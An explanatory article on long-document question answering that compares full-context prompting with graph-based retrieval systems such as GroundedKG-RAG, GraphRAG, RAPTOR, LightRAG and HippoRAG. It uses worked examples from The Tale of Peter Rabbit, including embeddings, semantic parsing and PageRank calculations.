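# Knowledge-graph retrieval versus full-context prompting for answering questions about long documents

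## What does it mean to ground an answer in a book?

An answer is grounded in a document when it is based on words that a reader can find there and check. Long-document question answering means answering questions about a text, such as a novel or a contract, that is too long to reread each time. Language models now do much of this work, and developers set them up in two main ways. Full-context prompting puts the entire document in the model's prompt with the question. Retrieval searches the document first and gives the model only the parts that seem relevant. Some retrieval systems search using a knowledge graph, which is a network of the people, things and events in the text.

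Take a question about Beatrix Potter's *The Tale of Peter Rabbit*, in which a young rabbit sneaks into Mr. McGregor's vegetable garden and comes home exhausted, without his jacket and shoes. What does Peter have for dinner after getting back home? Zhang and Marfurt (2026), in *GroundedKG-RAG*, put this question to a system of the same name, which uses a graph to pick original sentences out of a book. With their template, a full-context prompt looks like this:

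> Please answer the question based on the following content. Content: (the whole story, from the title to the last line). Question: What does Peter have for dinner after getting back home?

A retrieval prompt has the same instruction and the same question, with much less in between:

> Please answer the question based on the following content. Content: "His mother put him to bed and made some camomile tea …" "But Flopsy, Mopsy and Cottontail had bread and milk and blackberries for supper." Question: What does Peter have for dinner after getting back home?

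The second prompt is a trimmed version. The search in fact returned 36 sentences, well over half of this very short story, with these two among them. The first goes on to say that Peter's mother gave him a dose of the tea, and "camomile tea" is the reference answer, the one that the question's human annotators supplied. (A strict reader could object that a dose of tea is no dinner and that Peter went without.)

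### How software finds the right sentences

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. "Tea" is probably one token, while a rarer word like "camomile" may take two or three. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can process at once. Peter's whole adventure fits in any current model's window, so the limit only matters for longer books.

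Retrieval begins by cutting the document into pieces called chunks. The end of the story, from Peter's return home through his sisters' supper, would make a sensible chunk. Where the cuts fall can matter a good deal, because if one falls between the tea and the supper, a search may return the supper without the tea.

To search by meaning, most systems then compute an embedding for each piece of text. This is a list of numbers that represents the text, and texts with similar meaning get similar numbers. Real embeddings run to hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the idea. Suppose that "dinner" has the embedding (4, 3), "supper" has (3, 4) and "scare-crow" has (−3, 4). Cosine similarity measures how nearly two such lists point in the same direction:

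cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The bottom multiplies their lengths, which are all 5 here. For "dinner" and "supper" the result is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. For "dinner" and "scare-crow" it is (−12 + 12) / 25 = 0. A search for "dinner" would therefore find the supper sentence, even though it does not contain the word "dinner".

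Cosine similarity measures how alike two texts are, which is useful, but a text can closely resemble a question without answering it. For this question, the sentence with the answer mentions a bed and some tea but no meal, while the sentence most similar to the question is about someone else's supper.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a text for relevant parts, and a model then answers from those parts alone. In the basic form, called passage retrieval, the system compares the question with chunks of the text and returns the best matches.

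A knowledge graph adds structure to the search. Its nodes are entities or events, and its edges are the relations between them. An edge and its two nodes are usually written as a triple, such as (Peter's mother, gave, camomile tea) or (Cottontail, ate, blackberries). The second triple links the blackberries to Cottontail, so a system searching for what *Peter* ate can, in principle, exclude them, which it could not do from a similarity score for the whole sentence alone.

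But a triple also leaves out information. The one about the tea omits the bed, the fact that it was only a dose, and even Peter. *PAGE-RAG* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026) describes a graph built automatically from a long document as a lossy projection of it, useful for navigating the text but not a replacement for it. One remedy is to store every node and edge with the sentence it came from, and to give the model that sentence instead of the triple. Sentences retrieved this way are called graph-linked sentences, and GroundedKG-RAG uses them.

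In 2020, researchers introduced RAG, which connects a language model to a searchable store of text so that its answers can draw on more than its training data. According to Chen and colleagues, passage retrieval treats a document as a flat collection of chunks and gives little help with connections between distant passages. Graph-based versions of RAG came later to address this weakness. The best known, Microsoft's GraphRAG (2024), uses a language model to extract a graph of entities and summarize groups of related ones, so that it can answer questions about a whole collection of texts.

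### Four kinds of answer

Suppose the model has the tea sentence in its prompt and uses it to answer, "Camomile tea, which his mother made." The answer is correct because it matches the reference answer. It is also faithful, meaning the source document supports every claim in it.

A model can also give the same reply from what it learned in training. *Peter Rabbit* is out of copyright and one of the most widely copied children's stories in English. Zhang and Marfurt assume that the model they used had seen their test books in training, and perhaps the test questions and answers too. Such a model could reply "Camomile tea" with no document in the prompt, which is called a closed-book answer, or with only the passage about the sisters' supper. The answer would be correct, and the book would confirm it, but the model would have recalled it from training rather than read it in the text supplied.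 The reply doesn't show this difference, so a scoring method that only compares replies with reference answers will give it full marks.

Whether a model answers from the supplied text or from memory matters because the people who most need grounded answers tend to have documents that no model has seen, such as a confidential contract. A model has no memory of such a document to fall back on, so a high score on famous books may be a poor predictor of how well it will do.

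The third kind of answer takes its words from the book but is still wrong. Zhang and Marfurt's system actually gave one, "Bread and milk and blackberries." The words come from a sentence that the search had retrieved, but that sentence is about Flopsy, Mopsy and Cottontail, who had stayed out of the garden, and the question was about Peter. Errors like this are a problem for anyone who relies on citations. If a system printed this sentence next to its answer, a reader in a hurry might well take it as proof, because it is a genuine sentence about supper on the right evening. The reader would have to check that it supports the claim about Peter.

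The fourth kind is a fabrication, a specific answer to a question that the document does not answer. Suppose the question is instead what Peter's mother sweetened the camomile tea with. The story doesn't say, so a model that replies "A spoonful of honey" has made it up. The right response would have been a refusal, a statement that the available text does not answer the question. A fabricated detail is hard to catch because it tends to be plausible, as honey in camomile tea is, and a reader can confirm that it is missing from the book only by searching the whole text.

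When the model gets only part of the book, an answer can be checked against either the whole book or the prompt. The story supports the recalled answer "Camomile tea", but a prompt containing only the supper sentence does not. Conversely, a refusal can be correct given the prompt even though the book contains the answer.

### Why not always supply the whole book?

A few years ago, a whole book would not fit in a model's prompt. A single novel now usually does. Besides *Peter Rabbit*, Zhang and Marfurt used *The Phantom of the Opera*, at about 90,000 words, and *Robinson Crusoe*, at about 120,000. According to Google's developer guide *Understand and count tokens*, 100 tokens make about 60 to 80 English words for its Gemini models. At that ratio, *Phantom* is about 112,000 to 150,000 tokens and *Crusoe* about 150,000 to 200,000. Other companies' models split text somewhat differently, so these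 figures are rough for them.

(Zhang and Marfurt put *Peter Rabbit* at about 5,000 words, which looks several times too high. Going by their numbering, the story has about 57 sentences, which would then average nearly 90 words each. The two in the prompt above have 22 and 13. A thousand words, or some 1,250 to 1,700 tokens, is a better guess.)

Context windows in late 2026 are far larger than either novel. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists a million tokens in chat for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.1. OpenAI's developer page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives that model a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with up to 922,000 for the prompt and the rest for the output. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), gives a window of up to a million. *Crusoe* would fill between a seventh and a little over a fifth of any of these windows, and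 both novels would fit together with space to spare. Some models still have smaller windows. Anthropic gives 200,000 tokens for Claude models that are not on its list, and at the upper estimate *Crusoe* alone would fill that, leaving no room for the question.

The choice now depends less on whether the book fits in the prompt than on cost and how well each method works. Model providers charge by the token, and in the simplest arrangement the user pays for the whole book again with every question. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model's price as $8 per million input tokens, so one question about *Crusoe* costs between $1.20 and $1.60 for input alone. If the provider has cached the processed book from an earlier question, reading it again costs $0.20 per million tokens, or three to four cents for *Crusoe*. Very long documents can also cost more per token. OpenAI doubles the input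 price of GPT-6 Astra for prompts of more than 272,000 tokens, a limit that *Crusoe* stays under.

Opinions differ on how much the cost matters. Google Cloud's *Long context* advises developers to start by putting everything into the context window, and treats RAG as one of several older workarounds that are still useful. Google earns money on every token, so it has an interest in giving this advice, but the advice is reasonable for a handful of questions about one novel. Chen and colleagues consider it often impractical to put a book-length corpus or a whole archive into the prompt for every query. Their argument is much stronger for an archive than for a novel. Anthropic offers windows of a million tokens but still uses RAG in Claude's "projects", where users can collect more material than the model should load at once.

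The other objection to long prompts is that a model may not use the evidence they contain. In *Crusoe*, the evidence for an answer may be one sentence among 120,000 words, many of them about the same man on the same island. Chen and colleagues warn that when evidence is buried in a long context, a model may fall back on associations from its training and still write a fluent answer. The reader then gets the second or fourth kind of answer, even though the prompt contained everything needed for the first.

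Retrieval shortens the prompt but carries a different risk, because the model cannot read any passage the search misses. Retrieval recall is the share of the evidence needed for a question that the search finds. The question about Peter's dinner needs only one sentence of evidence, so recall is either 0 or 100%. If the search returned the passage about his sisters' supper but missed the one about his tea, a careful model would decline to answer, although the answer is in the book. A less careful model would wrongly answer "blackberries", and one that had memorized the story would answer "camomile tea", which would hide the search failure.

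## How does a graph pick sentences from a book?

GroundedKG-RAG does most of its processing before anyone asks a question. Software splits the book into sentences, replaces pronouns with names, parses each sentence into actions and participants, and joins the parses into one graph. When someone asks a question, the same software turns it into a small graph, finds the most similar nodes in the book's graph, and collects the sentences those nodes came from. The system uses a large language model, OpenAI's gpt-5-nano, only at the end, to write an answer from what the search found.

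Zhang and Marfurt deliberately kept the large model out of the earlier steps. In several older systems, a language model writes descriptions of the book for the search to use, and those descriptions can contain things that aren't in the book. In their system, every node and edge comes from parsing a particular sentence and links back to it. When the parsers make mistakes, the search retrieves the wrong sentence, but that sentence still comes from the book.

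### Splitting the text and replacing pronouns

One program cuts the book into chunks at paragraph boundaries, without overlap, and spaCy, a language-processing library, cuts the chunks into sentences. (Zhang and Marfurt give the chunk size as 5,000 tokens, but their sentence labels divide *Peter Rabbit* between two chunks, and the whole story has fewer than 2,000 tokens. Perhaps the program counted characters instead, in which case the chunks of the longer books were also much smaller than stated.)

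The next step is coreference resolution, which identifies words that refer to the same person or thing. In *The Tale of Peter Rabbit* (Potter, 1902), the sentence about the tea begins "His mother put him to bed" and ends "she gave a dose of it to Peter!" The software changes "his mother" and "she" to "Peter's mother", "him" to "Peter" and "it" to "some camomile tea". The result is repetitive, but a program can now identify who did what from that sentence alone.

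Coreference resolution matters because the parsers process one sentence at a time. "He found a door in a wall" is about Peter, while "He began to turn them over carefully" is about Mr. McGregor, who is searching under flower-pots. Without coreference resolution, the graph would link both sentences to a node called "he", and a search for Peter could miss the sentence about the door.

In *From Ambiguity to Accuracy*, Jang, Hong and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to replace pronouns with names in short texts, then compared ordinary passage retrieval with and without the replacements. The gains were small. For the embedding model that improved most, a ranking score with a maximum of 1 rose from 0.814 to 0.826. Question answering seemed to gain far more. On a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, Qwen2.5 7B's score for overlap with the reference answer rose from 0.40 to 0.80. But the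 same model did not improve at all on a set of yes/no questions, and it is hard to see how pronouns alone could account for a doubling. The retrieval result is more relevant to GroundedKG-RAG, and it suggests a modest benefit.

For this step Zhang and Marfurt used fastcoref, a software package that Otmazgin, Cattan and Goldberg (2022) introduced in *F-coref*. Its faster model processes 2,800 documents in 25 seconds on one graphics processor and is only slightly less accurate than the slower model, which takes 6 minutes. But those documents are texts such as news articles, cut into pieces that average under 500 tokens. In *BookCoref*, Martinelli, Bonomo and colleagues (2025) built a test from whole books, where two mentions of the same character are typically tens of thousands of tokens apart. They found that current systems do worse on it than on short texts. In earlier work that they cite,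 the best system scored only 36% on George Orwell's *Animal Farm*.

Zhang and Marfurt do not report how often the replacements were wrong in their three books. *Robinson Crusoe* must be a hard case, since Crusoe narrates the story and may refer to himself only as "I" for long stretches.

The software stores each original sentence next to its rewritten version so that the answering model can have the author's own words. But the two versions may have been mixed. The tea sentence that Zhang and Marfurt print among their search results still has "his mother" and "she", but has "some camomile tea" where Potter wrote "it". This replacement is harmless, but a wrong one would put a claim the author never made into the evidence.

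### Two parsers on one sentence

With the names in place, a parser turns each sentence into a structure of actions and participants. Zhang and Marfurt tried two kinds.

Semantic role labelling (SRL) identifies who did what to whom. *LLMs Can Also Do Well!* (2025) divides it into two steps, predicate identification and argument labelling. The parser first finds a verb, then finds the phrases that belong to it and gives each a role. The roles go back to Palmer, Gildea and Kingsbury (2005), who numbered them separately for each verb in *The Proposition Bank* because they saw no good way to define one set for all verbs. Arg0 (or A0) is generally the one who acts, and A1 the thing acted on. The higher numbers vary by verb. For "kick", A2 is the instrument, which is a foot by default, while for "accept" it is the person one accepts something from. A phrase can keep the same role when its grammatical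 position changes. The window is the object in "John broke the window" and the subject in "The window broke", but its role is the same in both.

For the tea sentence, after the pronouns have gone, SRL gives this:

| Verb | A0 | A1 | A2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| put | Peter's mother | Peter | to bed |
| made | Peter's mother | some camomile tea | |
| gave | Peter's mother | a dose of some camomile tea | to Peter |

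Each verb becomes an action node and each phrase an entity node. "Peter" and "to Peter" are different strings, so the same rabbit gets two nodes. The tea also gets two. SRL cannot join these duplicates, because a role only relates a phrase to its verb. Palmer and colleagues call their scheme shallow for this kind of reason and state that it does not represent coreference.

Abstract meaning representation (AMR) draws a single graph for the whole sentence. Banarescu, Bonial and colleagues (2013), in *Abstract Meaning Representation for Sembanking*, designed it to give sentences with the same basic meaning the same graph, however they are worded. It borrows the numbered roles, but it also gives every entity a variable and uses that variable again whenever the entity returns. In "The boy wants to go", for example, there is one node for the boy, with one edge from the wanting and another from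 the going. In the parse of the tea sentence, p2 stands for the mother, p3 for Peter, b for the bed and t for the tea:

| Action | A0 | A1 | A2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| put-01 | p2 (mother) | p3 (Peter) | b (bed) |
| make-01 | p2 (mother) | t (tea) | |
| dose-01 | p2 (mother) | p3 (Peter) | t (tea) |

The six different phrases in the first table become four participants. The tea node keeps wordings such as "camomile tea" and "a dose of camomile tea" as extra texts.

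The last row has "dose-01", although the verb in the book is "gave" and Zhang and Marfurt's explanation has "give-01". The difference arises because AMR drops verbs that add little meaning of their own, so "The girl made adjustments to the machine" gets the same graph as "The girl adjusted the machine". The parser apparently treated "gave a dose of tea to Peter" as "dosed Peter with tea". That reading is fair, but it means a question about what Peter's mother *gave* him has to match a node called "dose".

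AMR also discards tense and the distinction between events that happened and events that someone only wanted or imagined. Mr. McGregor intends to pop a sieve on top of Peter, who wriggles out in time, but the graph gives the popping the same status as the wriggling. A system that answered from the graph alone could easily get this wrong. GroundedKG-RAG gives the model the original sentence, which still contains the word "intended."

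A sentence does not always have one right parse. When four experts annotated the same sentences, their graphs overlapped with an agreed version by an average of 0.83 for news and 0.79 for web text, where 1 would be identical. GroundedKG-RAG uses a parser from the software library amrlib. According to *Models*, a page of amrlib's documentation, the library's best parsers are pretrained language models fine-tuned to turn a sentence into a graph. Zhang and Marfurt used OpenAI's models to write the answers and ran the rest of their experiments on a single graphics processor.

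### From parses to one graph

Each node in the finished graph has a name, a type (entity or action), a list of the words and phrases that refer to it, and a list of the sentences it comes from. Each edge lists the two nodes it joins, their relation, and its source sentences. From the tea sentence, the software makes an edge with the role A1 between "give" and the tea. It makes another edge marked "next" from "make" to "give", because Peter's mother made the tea before she gave it to him.

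Zhang and Marfurt do not explain how the software orders events. If it follows word order, it will sometimes get the sequence wrong. For example, Peter rushes all over the garden because he has forgotten the way to the gate. The forgetting happened first, even though it comes later in the sentence.

AMR merges mentions only within a sentence, so the software relies on the names from coreference resolution to connect one sentence with the next. "Old Mrs. Rabbit" and "Peter's mother" are the same animal, but she will have two nodes unless coreference resolution has matched the two names. Actions seem to stay separate regardless. Labels such as "eat_26" and "eat_27" in the published examples suggest that each act of eating gets its own node, while a single node for Peter is linked to sentences throughout the story.

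The graph for *Peter Rabbit* has 300 nodes and 700 edges. The graph for *The Phantom of the Opera* has 25,000 nodes and 56,000 edges, and the one for *Robinson Crusoe* has 33,000 nodes and 80,000 edges.

### Turning nodes into numbers

To search the graph by meaning, the software computes an embedding for each node. The basic node embedding combines the node's name with the average of its wordings:

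Embed(v) = α f(name) + (1 − α) · (1/p) · [f(text₁) + … + f(textₚ)]

Here v is the node, f is a small pretrained embedding model, p is the number of wordings, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the name counts. For the tea node, the name is "tea" and the texts include "camomile tea".

This formula takes no account of the edges. The tea would have the same embedding if Mr. McGregor had made it. Zhang and Marfurt therefore tried two versions that mix in the neighbours, meaning the nodes at the other end of v's edges. The average-neighbour embedding treats all q of them alike:

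NeighborEmbed(v) = β Embed(v) + (1 − β) · (1/q) · [Embed(v₁) + … + Embed(v_q)]

With β = 0.8, four fifths of the mix comes from the node itself and one fifth from its neighbours, so the tea takes on a little of "make" and "dose". For a main character the average covers a great many actions, most of them irrelevant to any one question. The attention-based embedding gives more weight to neighbours that resemble the node:

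Attn(v, vⱼ) = exp(Embed(v) · Embed(vⱼ)) / Σₖ exp(Embed(v) · Embed(vₖ))

AttentionEmbed(v) = β Embed(v) + (1 − β) · Σⱼ Attn(v, vⱼ) Embed(vⱼ)

The first line, a softmax, turns the similarities into positive weights that add up to 1. Zhang and Marfurt scale every embedding to length 1, so the similarities lie between −1 and 1 and the weights differ only moderately. For example, two neighbours with similarities of 0.6 and 0.2 would get weights of about 0.6 and 0.4.

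### From a question to a set of sentences

A question goes through the same steps as the book. "What does Peter have for dinner after getting back home?" becomes a handful of nodes, among them "Peter", "have", "for dinner" and "back home". The software compares each question node u with every node v in the book's graph and keeps the K most similar:

TopK(u) = the K nodes v with the highest cos(Embed(v), Embed(u))

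It then pools the sentences of all the nodes it has kept:

S = every sentence linked to a node in TopK(u), for any question node u

In the best version K is 10. For "for dinner", the matches included "for supper" and two acts of eating, and for "back home" they included "home" and "go back". (The prepositions in these names suggest that the example comes from an SRL graph, since AMR drops most of them.)

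This example uses invented embeddings. The question "What did Peter's mother brew?" has two nodes, "mother" at (5, 0) and "brew" at (0, 5), and K is 2. Sentence A is about the tea. In sentence B, Peter's mother is busy cooking, and in sentence C, his father has his accident in the garden.

| Node in the book's graph | Embedding | Similarity to "mother" | Similarity to "brew" | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
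| mother | (5, 0) | 1.0 | 0.0 | A, B |
| father | (4, −3) | 0.8 | −0.6 | C |
| tea | (3, 4) | 0.6 | 0.8 | A |
| make | (−4, 3) | −0.8 | 0.6 | A |

All the embeddings have length 5 again, so the cosine for "tea" and "brew" is (3 × 0 + 4 × 5) / 25 = 0.8. The two best matches for "mother" are "mother" and "father", which bring in sentences A, B and C. The two best for "brew" are "tea" and "make", which bring in A again. The model receives all three sentences, including the one about the father, which was retrieved because "father" has a similar embedding to "mother".

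We can use the same numbers to see why one might expect the neighbours to help. Suppose "make" is the only neighbour of "tea", and "mother" is the only neighbour of "brew" in the question. With β = 0.8, the average-neighbour embedding moves "tea" to (1.6, 3.8) and "brew" to (1, 4), which raises their similarity from 0.80 to 0.99.

In a real story, a main character's node brings in a lot of text. The question about Peter's dinner returned 36 sentences. Another of Zhang and Marfurt's example questions, about where Peter sees his lost clothing, also returned 36, and 33 of them were the same. Evidently, the model received most of these sentences because the questions mentioned Peter, and only a few depended on the rest of the question. A third question, about the young rabbits' father, did not mention Peter and returned only eight sentences.

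### Which choices made a difference?

Zhang and Marfurt changed one part of the system at a time and scored the answers again. BERTScore measures how close an answer is in meaning to the reference answer, and ROUGE-L how far the two share the same words in the same order. On *Peter Rabbit* the results were as follows:

| Parser | K | Change | BERTScore | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRL | 5 | none | 52 | 30 |
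| SRL | 5 | similarity filter | 51 | 25 |
| AMR | 5 | none | 58 | 34 |
| AMR | 10 | none (best version) | 62 | 34 |
| AMR | 10 | average-neighbour embedding, β = 0.8 | 60 | 33 |
| AMR | 10 | attention-based embedding, β = 0.5 or 0.8 | 60 | 36 |
| AMR | 10 | similarity filter | 58 | 33 |

These differences are small, and the test has only around 30 questions per book. The exact-match scores on *Peter Rabbit* are consistent with a total of 30, so a single changed answer can move an average by up to three points. Zhang and Marfurt report no repeated runs. The six-point gap between the parsers is the largest in BERTScore and probably the most trustworthy, because it also has a plausible explanation. Every word in an SRL node counts equally, so "Peter's father" may be scored as closer to "Peter's mother" than to "the four little kids' father". An AMR node is named after its central concept, which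 is "father" in both phrases about the father, so those two match.

Increasing K from 5 to 10 raised BERTScore by four points but did not improve ROUGE-L. Zhang and Marfurt attribute the gain to the useful node sometimes being far down the list. For example, a search for "Peter" ranks Peter and his sister above "Peter's jacket", even when the jacket is the answer.

Using the neighbours did not clearly improve the results. Both neighbour embeddings lost two points of BERTScore, though the attention-based one gained two points in ROUGE-L. Averaging changed up to half of the ten best matches, which Zhang and Marfurt attribute to outliers among the neighbours. Attention changed 10 to 20% of them, often in the lowest places. Because the softmax is so gentle, one would have expected the two methods to behave more alike.

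They also tried two filters to thin out the retrieved sentences. The first compares each sentence as a whole with the question, as passage retrieval does, and drops any with a similarity below 0.2. It cost four points of BERTScore. Zhang and Marfurt illustrate the problem with the question of what Peter did after arriving home. A sentence saying that he arrived home exhausted resembles the question closely but doesn't answer it, while one saying that he ate and ran to bed answers it and falls below the threshold. (Neither sentence is in Potter's story, so the example must be a loose paraphrase.)

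The second filter counts how many of the retrieved nodes link to a sentence and keeps only sentences with at least two. In the invented example above, it correctly keeps only the tea sentence, which has links from three nodes, while each of the others has a link from one. Zhang and Marfurt report results for this filter only on *Robinson Crusoe*, where BERTScore fell from 46 to 43 and exact matches from 40% to 30%. ROUGE-L fell to 23 from either 26 or 30, since their text and table give different starting values. A sentence that answers a question may mention only one of the things in the question, in which case the filter removes it.

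### The graph as an index

The best version does not use the graph's edges in its search. Edges could affect the search only through the neighbour embeddings, which this version leaves out. The software creates 80,000 edges for *Robinson Crusoe*, recording roles and the order of events, but the search compares only nodes. Zhang and Marfurt's introduction describes the search as using the graph's structure to find related nodes, but none of their retrieval formulas follows an edge.

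The rest works much like the index at the back of a book, except that it tolerates different wording. The parser determines which headings the index has, groups mentions of the same thing under one heading, and lists the sentences for each. The table suggests that this is useful, because switching from SRL to AMR mostly means getting better headings.

But an index cannot look up a relation. GroundedKG-RAG's edges connect the blackberries to Cottontail, not Peter, but it looks up "Peter" and "dinner" separately and pools the results, so it also retrieves his sisters' supper. AMR offers a way to search for relations. Banarescu and colleagues represent a question word by a special node, "amr-unknown", so the graph of "What did the girl find?" looks like the graph of a statement with a blank in it. A search could look for the same pattern in the book's graph and see what fills the blank. That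 would depend on the parser getting both graphs right, while matching single nodes tolerates more parsing errors. Zhang and Marfurt plan to improve both node matching and graph retrieval.

Other systems use structure in a similar way. *EnSI-RAG* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) builds records of the entities in a document, each with a type and a property, relation or other aspect, and links every record to its source passages. The system uses the records to find the passages, and the model answers from those passages. *PAGE-RAG* also uses its graph to navigate the text.

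Another approach is to put the parse itself in the prompt, in the hope that spelling out a sentence's structure helps the model understand it. Nguyen, Staiano and Sullivan (2026), in *On the (In)effectiveness of AMR Augmentation for Large Language Models*, found no clear benefit. They fine-tuned two models of about 8 billion parameters on nine single-sentence tasks, with and without AMR graphs next to the text. Two of 36 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, one in each direction, about what chance would produce. Earlier experiments had reported gains of up to 12 points, but against a weak baseline. On one task, the same text-only model scored 35.5 in those experiments and 90.9 in Nguyen and colleagues' own.

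Their result is a good reason to give the model plain sentences, as GroundedKG-RAG does. It doesn't show how much a parse helps to *find* sentences, because in their tests the model already had the right text.

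## What text do other graph systems give the model?

GroundedKG-RAG gives the answering model sentences from the book. Other systems give it extracted triples, or text that a language model wrote about the book in advance. The choice matters to anyone who wants to check an answer. Here is how each kind of text might describe the end of *Peter Rabbit*:

| Text in the prompt | Example | How a reader checks it |
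|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | "she gave a dose of it to Peter!" | Search the book for these words |
| Triple | (Peter's mother, gave, camomile tea) | Find the sentence behind it and judge whether it means the same |
| Summary | Peter comes home unwell, and his family looks after him. | Read everything the summary covers |

The summary is invented, and it contains a mistake. Only Peter's mother looks after him, while his sisters eat their supper. A reader has to go through the whole scene to notice this. A model that answered from the summary would repeat the mistake, and its answer would be consistent with its prompt.

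### GraphRAG: summaries of communities

*From Local to Global* (Edge, Trinh and colleagues, 2024) describes Microsoft's GraphRAG, which was designed for questions about a whole collection of texts, such as what its main themes are. The software cuts the texts into chunks, which were 600 tokens long in the paper's experiments. A language model then lists the important entities in each chunk and the relationships between them, and writes a short description of each entity and relationship.

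Edge and colleagues give the example of a passage about NeoChip, a fictional chipmaker that Quantum Systems acquired in 2016 and whose shares have just started trading. The extracted description is that Quantum Systems owned NeoChip "from 2016 until NeoChip became publicly traded". But the passage doesn't include when the ownership ended, or whether it did. Quantum Systems might have sold the company in 2019, or it might still own most of the shares. Edge and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of extraction is really summarizing, and that the relationships may not be explicit in the text.

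The software merges entities that have exactly the same name, and the model condenses their descriptions into one. Next, the Leiden algorithm divides the graph into communities, which are groups of nodes with many edges among themselves and few to the rest. A common score for such a division is its modularity:

Q = Σ [ L_c / m − (d_c / 2m)² ], summed over all communities c

Here m is the number of edges in the graph, L_c is the number inside community c, and d_c is the number of edge ends at its nodes. The second term is the share of edges expected inside the community by chance. For example, six characters might form two groups of three, with an edge between every pair in each group and one more edge joining the groups. The graph then has 7 edges, with 3 inside each group and 7 edge ends per group. Treating each group as a community gives a score of 2 × (3/7 − (7/14)²) = 0.36, while putting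 all six characters in one community gives 7/7 − (14/14)² = 0. The algorithm moves nodes between communities to raise the score. GraphRAG then runs it again inside each community until no community can be divided further.

A language model now writes a report on every community. For the smallest communities, the software adds descriptions of entities and relationships to the prompt, starting with the best-connected, until it is full. If the descriptions for a larger community don't fit, the software replaces some of them with the reports on the smaller communities inside it, so the top-level reports can be summaries of summaries.

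When someone asks a question, the software shuffles the reports from one level and divides them into batches. The model writes a partial answer from each batch and scores it from 0 to 100 for helpfulness. The software drops any answer that scores 0 and adds the rest to a new prompt, highest score first, until the prompt is full. The model then writes the final answer from that prompt.

By this point a model may have reworded a fact from the book five times: in the first description, the merged description, the report, the partial answer and the final answer. Higher levels add more rewordings. The last prompt contains the author's own sentences only if a model copied them at every stage. When Edge and colleagues had a model judge which answers best helped a user understand the topic, examples, quotations and citations mattered most. They suggest changing the extraction prompts to keep more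 of these details.

The GraphRAG software has other search modes. According to Zhang and Marfurt, it can search its entities, relationships and communities by embedding and add related entities to the results.

### RAPTOR: summaries without a graph

*RAPTOR* (Sarthi, Abdullah and colleagues, 2024) builds layers of summaries without a graph. The system splits a document into chunks of about 100 tokens, keeping sentences whole, and computes an embedding for each chunk. It then groups chunks with similar embeddings, even if they are far apart in the document, and can put one chunk in several groups. A language model summarizes each group. The system groups and summarizes the summaries in the same way until no further grouping is possible, which produces a tree with the original chunks at the bottom. On average, a summary covers nearly seven chunks or lower-level summaries and is a little over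 a quarter of their combined length.

Sarthi and colleagues first tried searching this tree from the top down, but got better results by ignoring its levels and comparing the question with every chunk and summary at once. The search collects the best matches up to 2,000 tokens, or about 20 texts. A prompt can therefore contain both passages from the document and summaries written by a model, and how easily a reader can check the answer depends on which of these the model used to answer.

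### LightRAG: two levels of search

*LightRAG* (Guo, Xia and colleagues, 2025) also uses mixed prompts. A language model extracts entities and relationships from chunks and writes a paragraph about each. The meaning can shift slightly at this stage. In one of the paper's examples, the sentence "Cardiologists assess symptoms to identify potential heart issues" becomes the relationship "Cardiologists diagnose Heart Disease".

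LightRAG stores each paragraph under search keys instead of forming communities. An entity has one key, its name, while a relationship can have several, including broad themes the model assigned to it.

For each question, the model writes one list of specific keywords and one of general keywords. For a question about beekeeping, the specific list might include "beekeeper" and "hive", and the general list "agriculture" and "environmental impact". The software matches the specific keywords with entities and the general ones with relationships, which gives the search its two levels. It then adds the immediate neighbours of these matches.

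The prompt contains the names and descriptions of these entities and relationships, along with excerpts from the original text. Each description includes the identifiers of the chunks it came from, so a reader can trace it back to them. But if a description and an excerpt contradict each other, as in the cardiology example, the answer may be based on either.

### HippoRAG: original passages, found by following edges

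*HippoRAG* (Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2024) also uses a language model to build the graph, but it uses the graph only to find passages. The answering model reads the passages themselves, so, as in GroundedKG-RAG, an error in the graph can give it the wrong text but not invented text. Unlike GroundedKG-RAG, HippoRAG follows the graph's edges when searching.

HippoRAG motivates its use of a graph with the example of a search for a Stanford professor who researches Alzheimer's disease. Suppose one passage says that a Professor Thomas works at Stanford and another mentions his work on Alzheimer's. Neither passage matches the question better than thousands of others about Stanford or Alzheimer's, but in the graph, Thomas is directly connected to both Stanford and Alzheimer's.

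To build the graph, the model extracts triples from each passage. The software adds an edge between any two phrases whose embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.8, which helps connect different names for the same thing. For each question, the model picks out the names in it, and the software finds the most similar node for each name. Personalized PageRank then starts from these nodes.

PageRank, known from Google's early web search, scores the nodes of a network by how often a random walk along the edges visits them. In the personalized version, the walk keeps restarting from chosen nodes. As *Equivalence of Personalized PageRank and Successor Representations* (2025) explains, a node's score is the long-run probability of finding the walk there. One can compute it by repeating a single step:

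p_new = r · s + (1 − r) · W p_old

Here p lists the probability of being at each node, and s is the starting distribution, split equally among the nodes from the question. W spreads each node's probability equally among its neighbours, and r is the chance of a restart, which Gutiérrez and colleagues set to 0.5.

Take the question "Who cooked Peter's father?" The only name in it is Peter, so the walk starts there. Suppose the graph has four characters in a row:

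Benjamin Bunny — Peter — Peter's father — Mrs. McGregor

Benjamin is Peter's cousin, and Mrs. McGregor put Peter's father in a pie. She is two links away from Peter.

| | Benjamin | Peter | Peter's father | Mrs. McGregor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After step 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| After step 2 | 0.125 | 0.6875 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| Long run | 0.156 | 0.622 | 0.178 | 0.044 |

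In the first step, half the probability restarts at Peter, and the other half is split equally between his two neighbours, so the father gets 0.25. In the second step, half of the father's 0.25 restarts at Peter, and the other half is split equally between the father's two neighbours. One of them is Mrs. McGregor, so the search reaches her with a probability of 0.0625, even though the question didn't mention her.

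The software then scores each passage by adding up the probabilities of the nodes in it, counting a node every time it appears. A passage that mentions Peter's father and Mrs. McGregor once each gets 0.178 + 0.044 = 0.22, whereas a search for the name "Peter" alone would have given it a score of 0.

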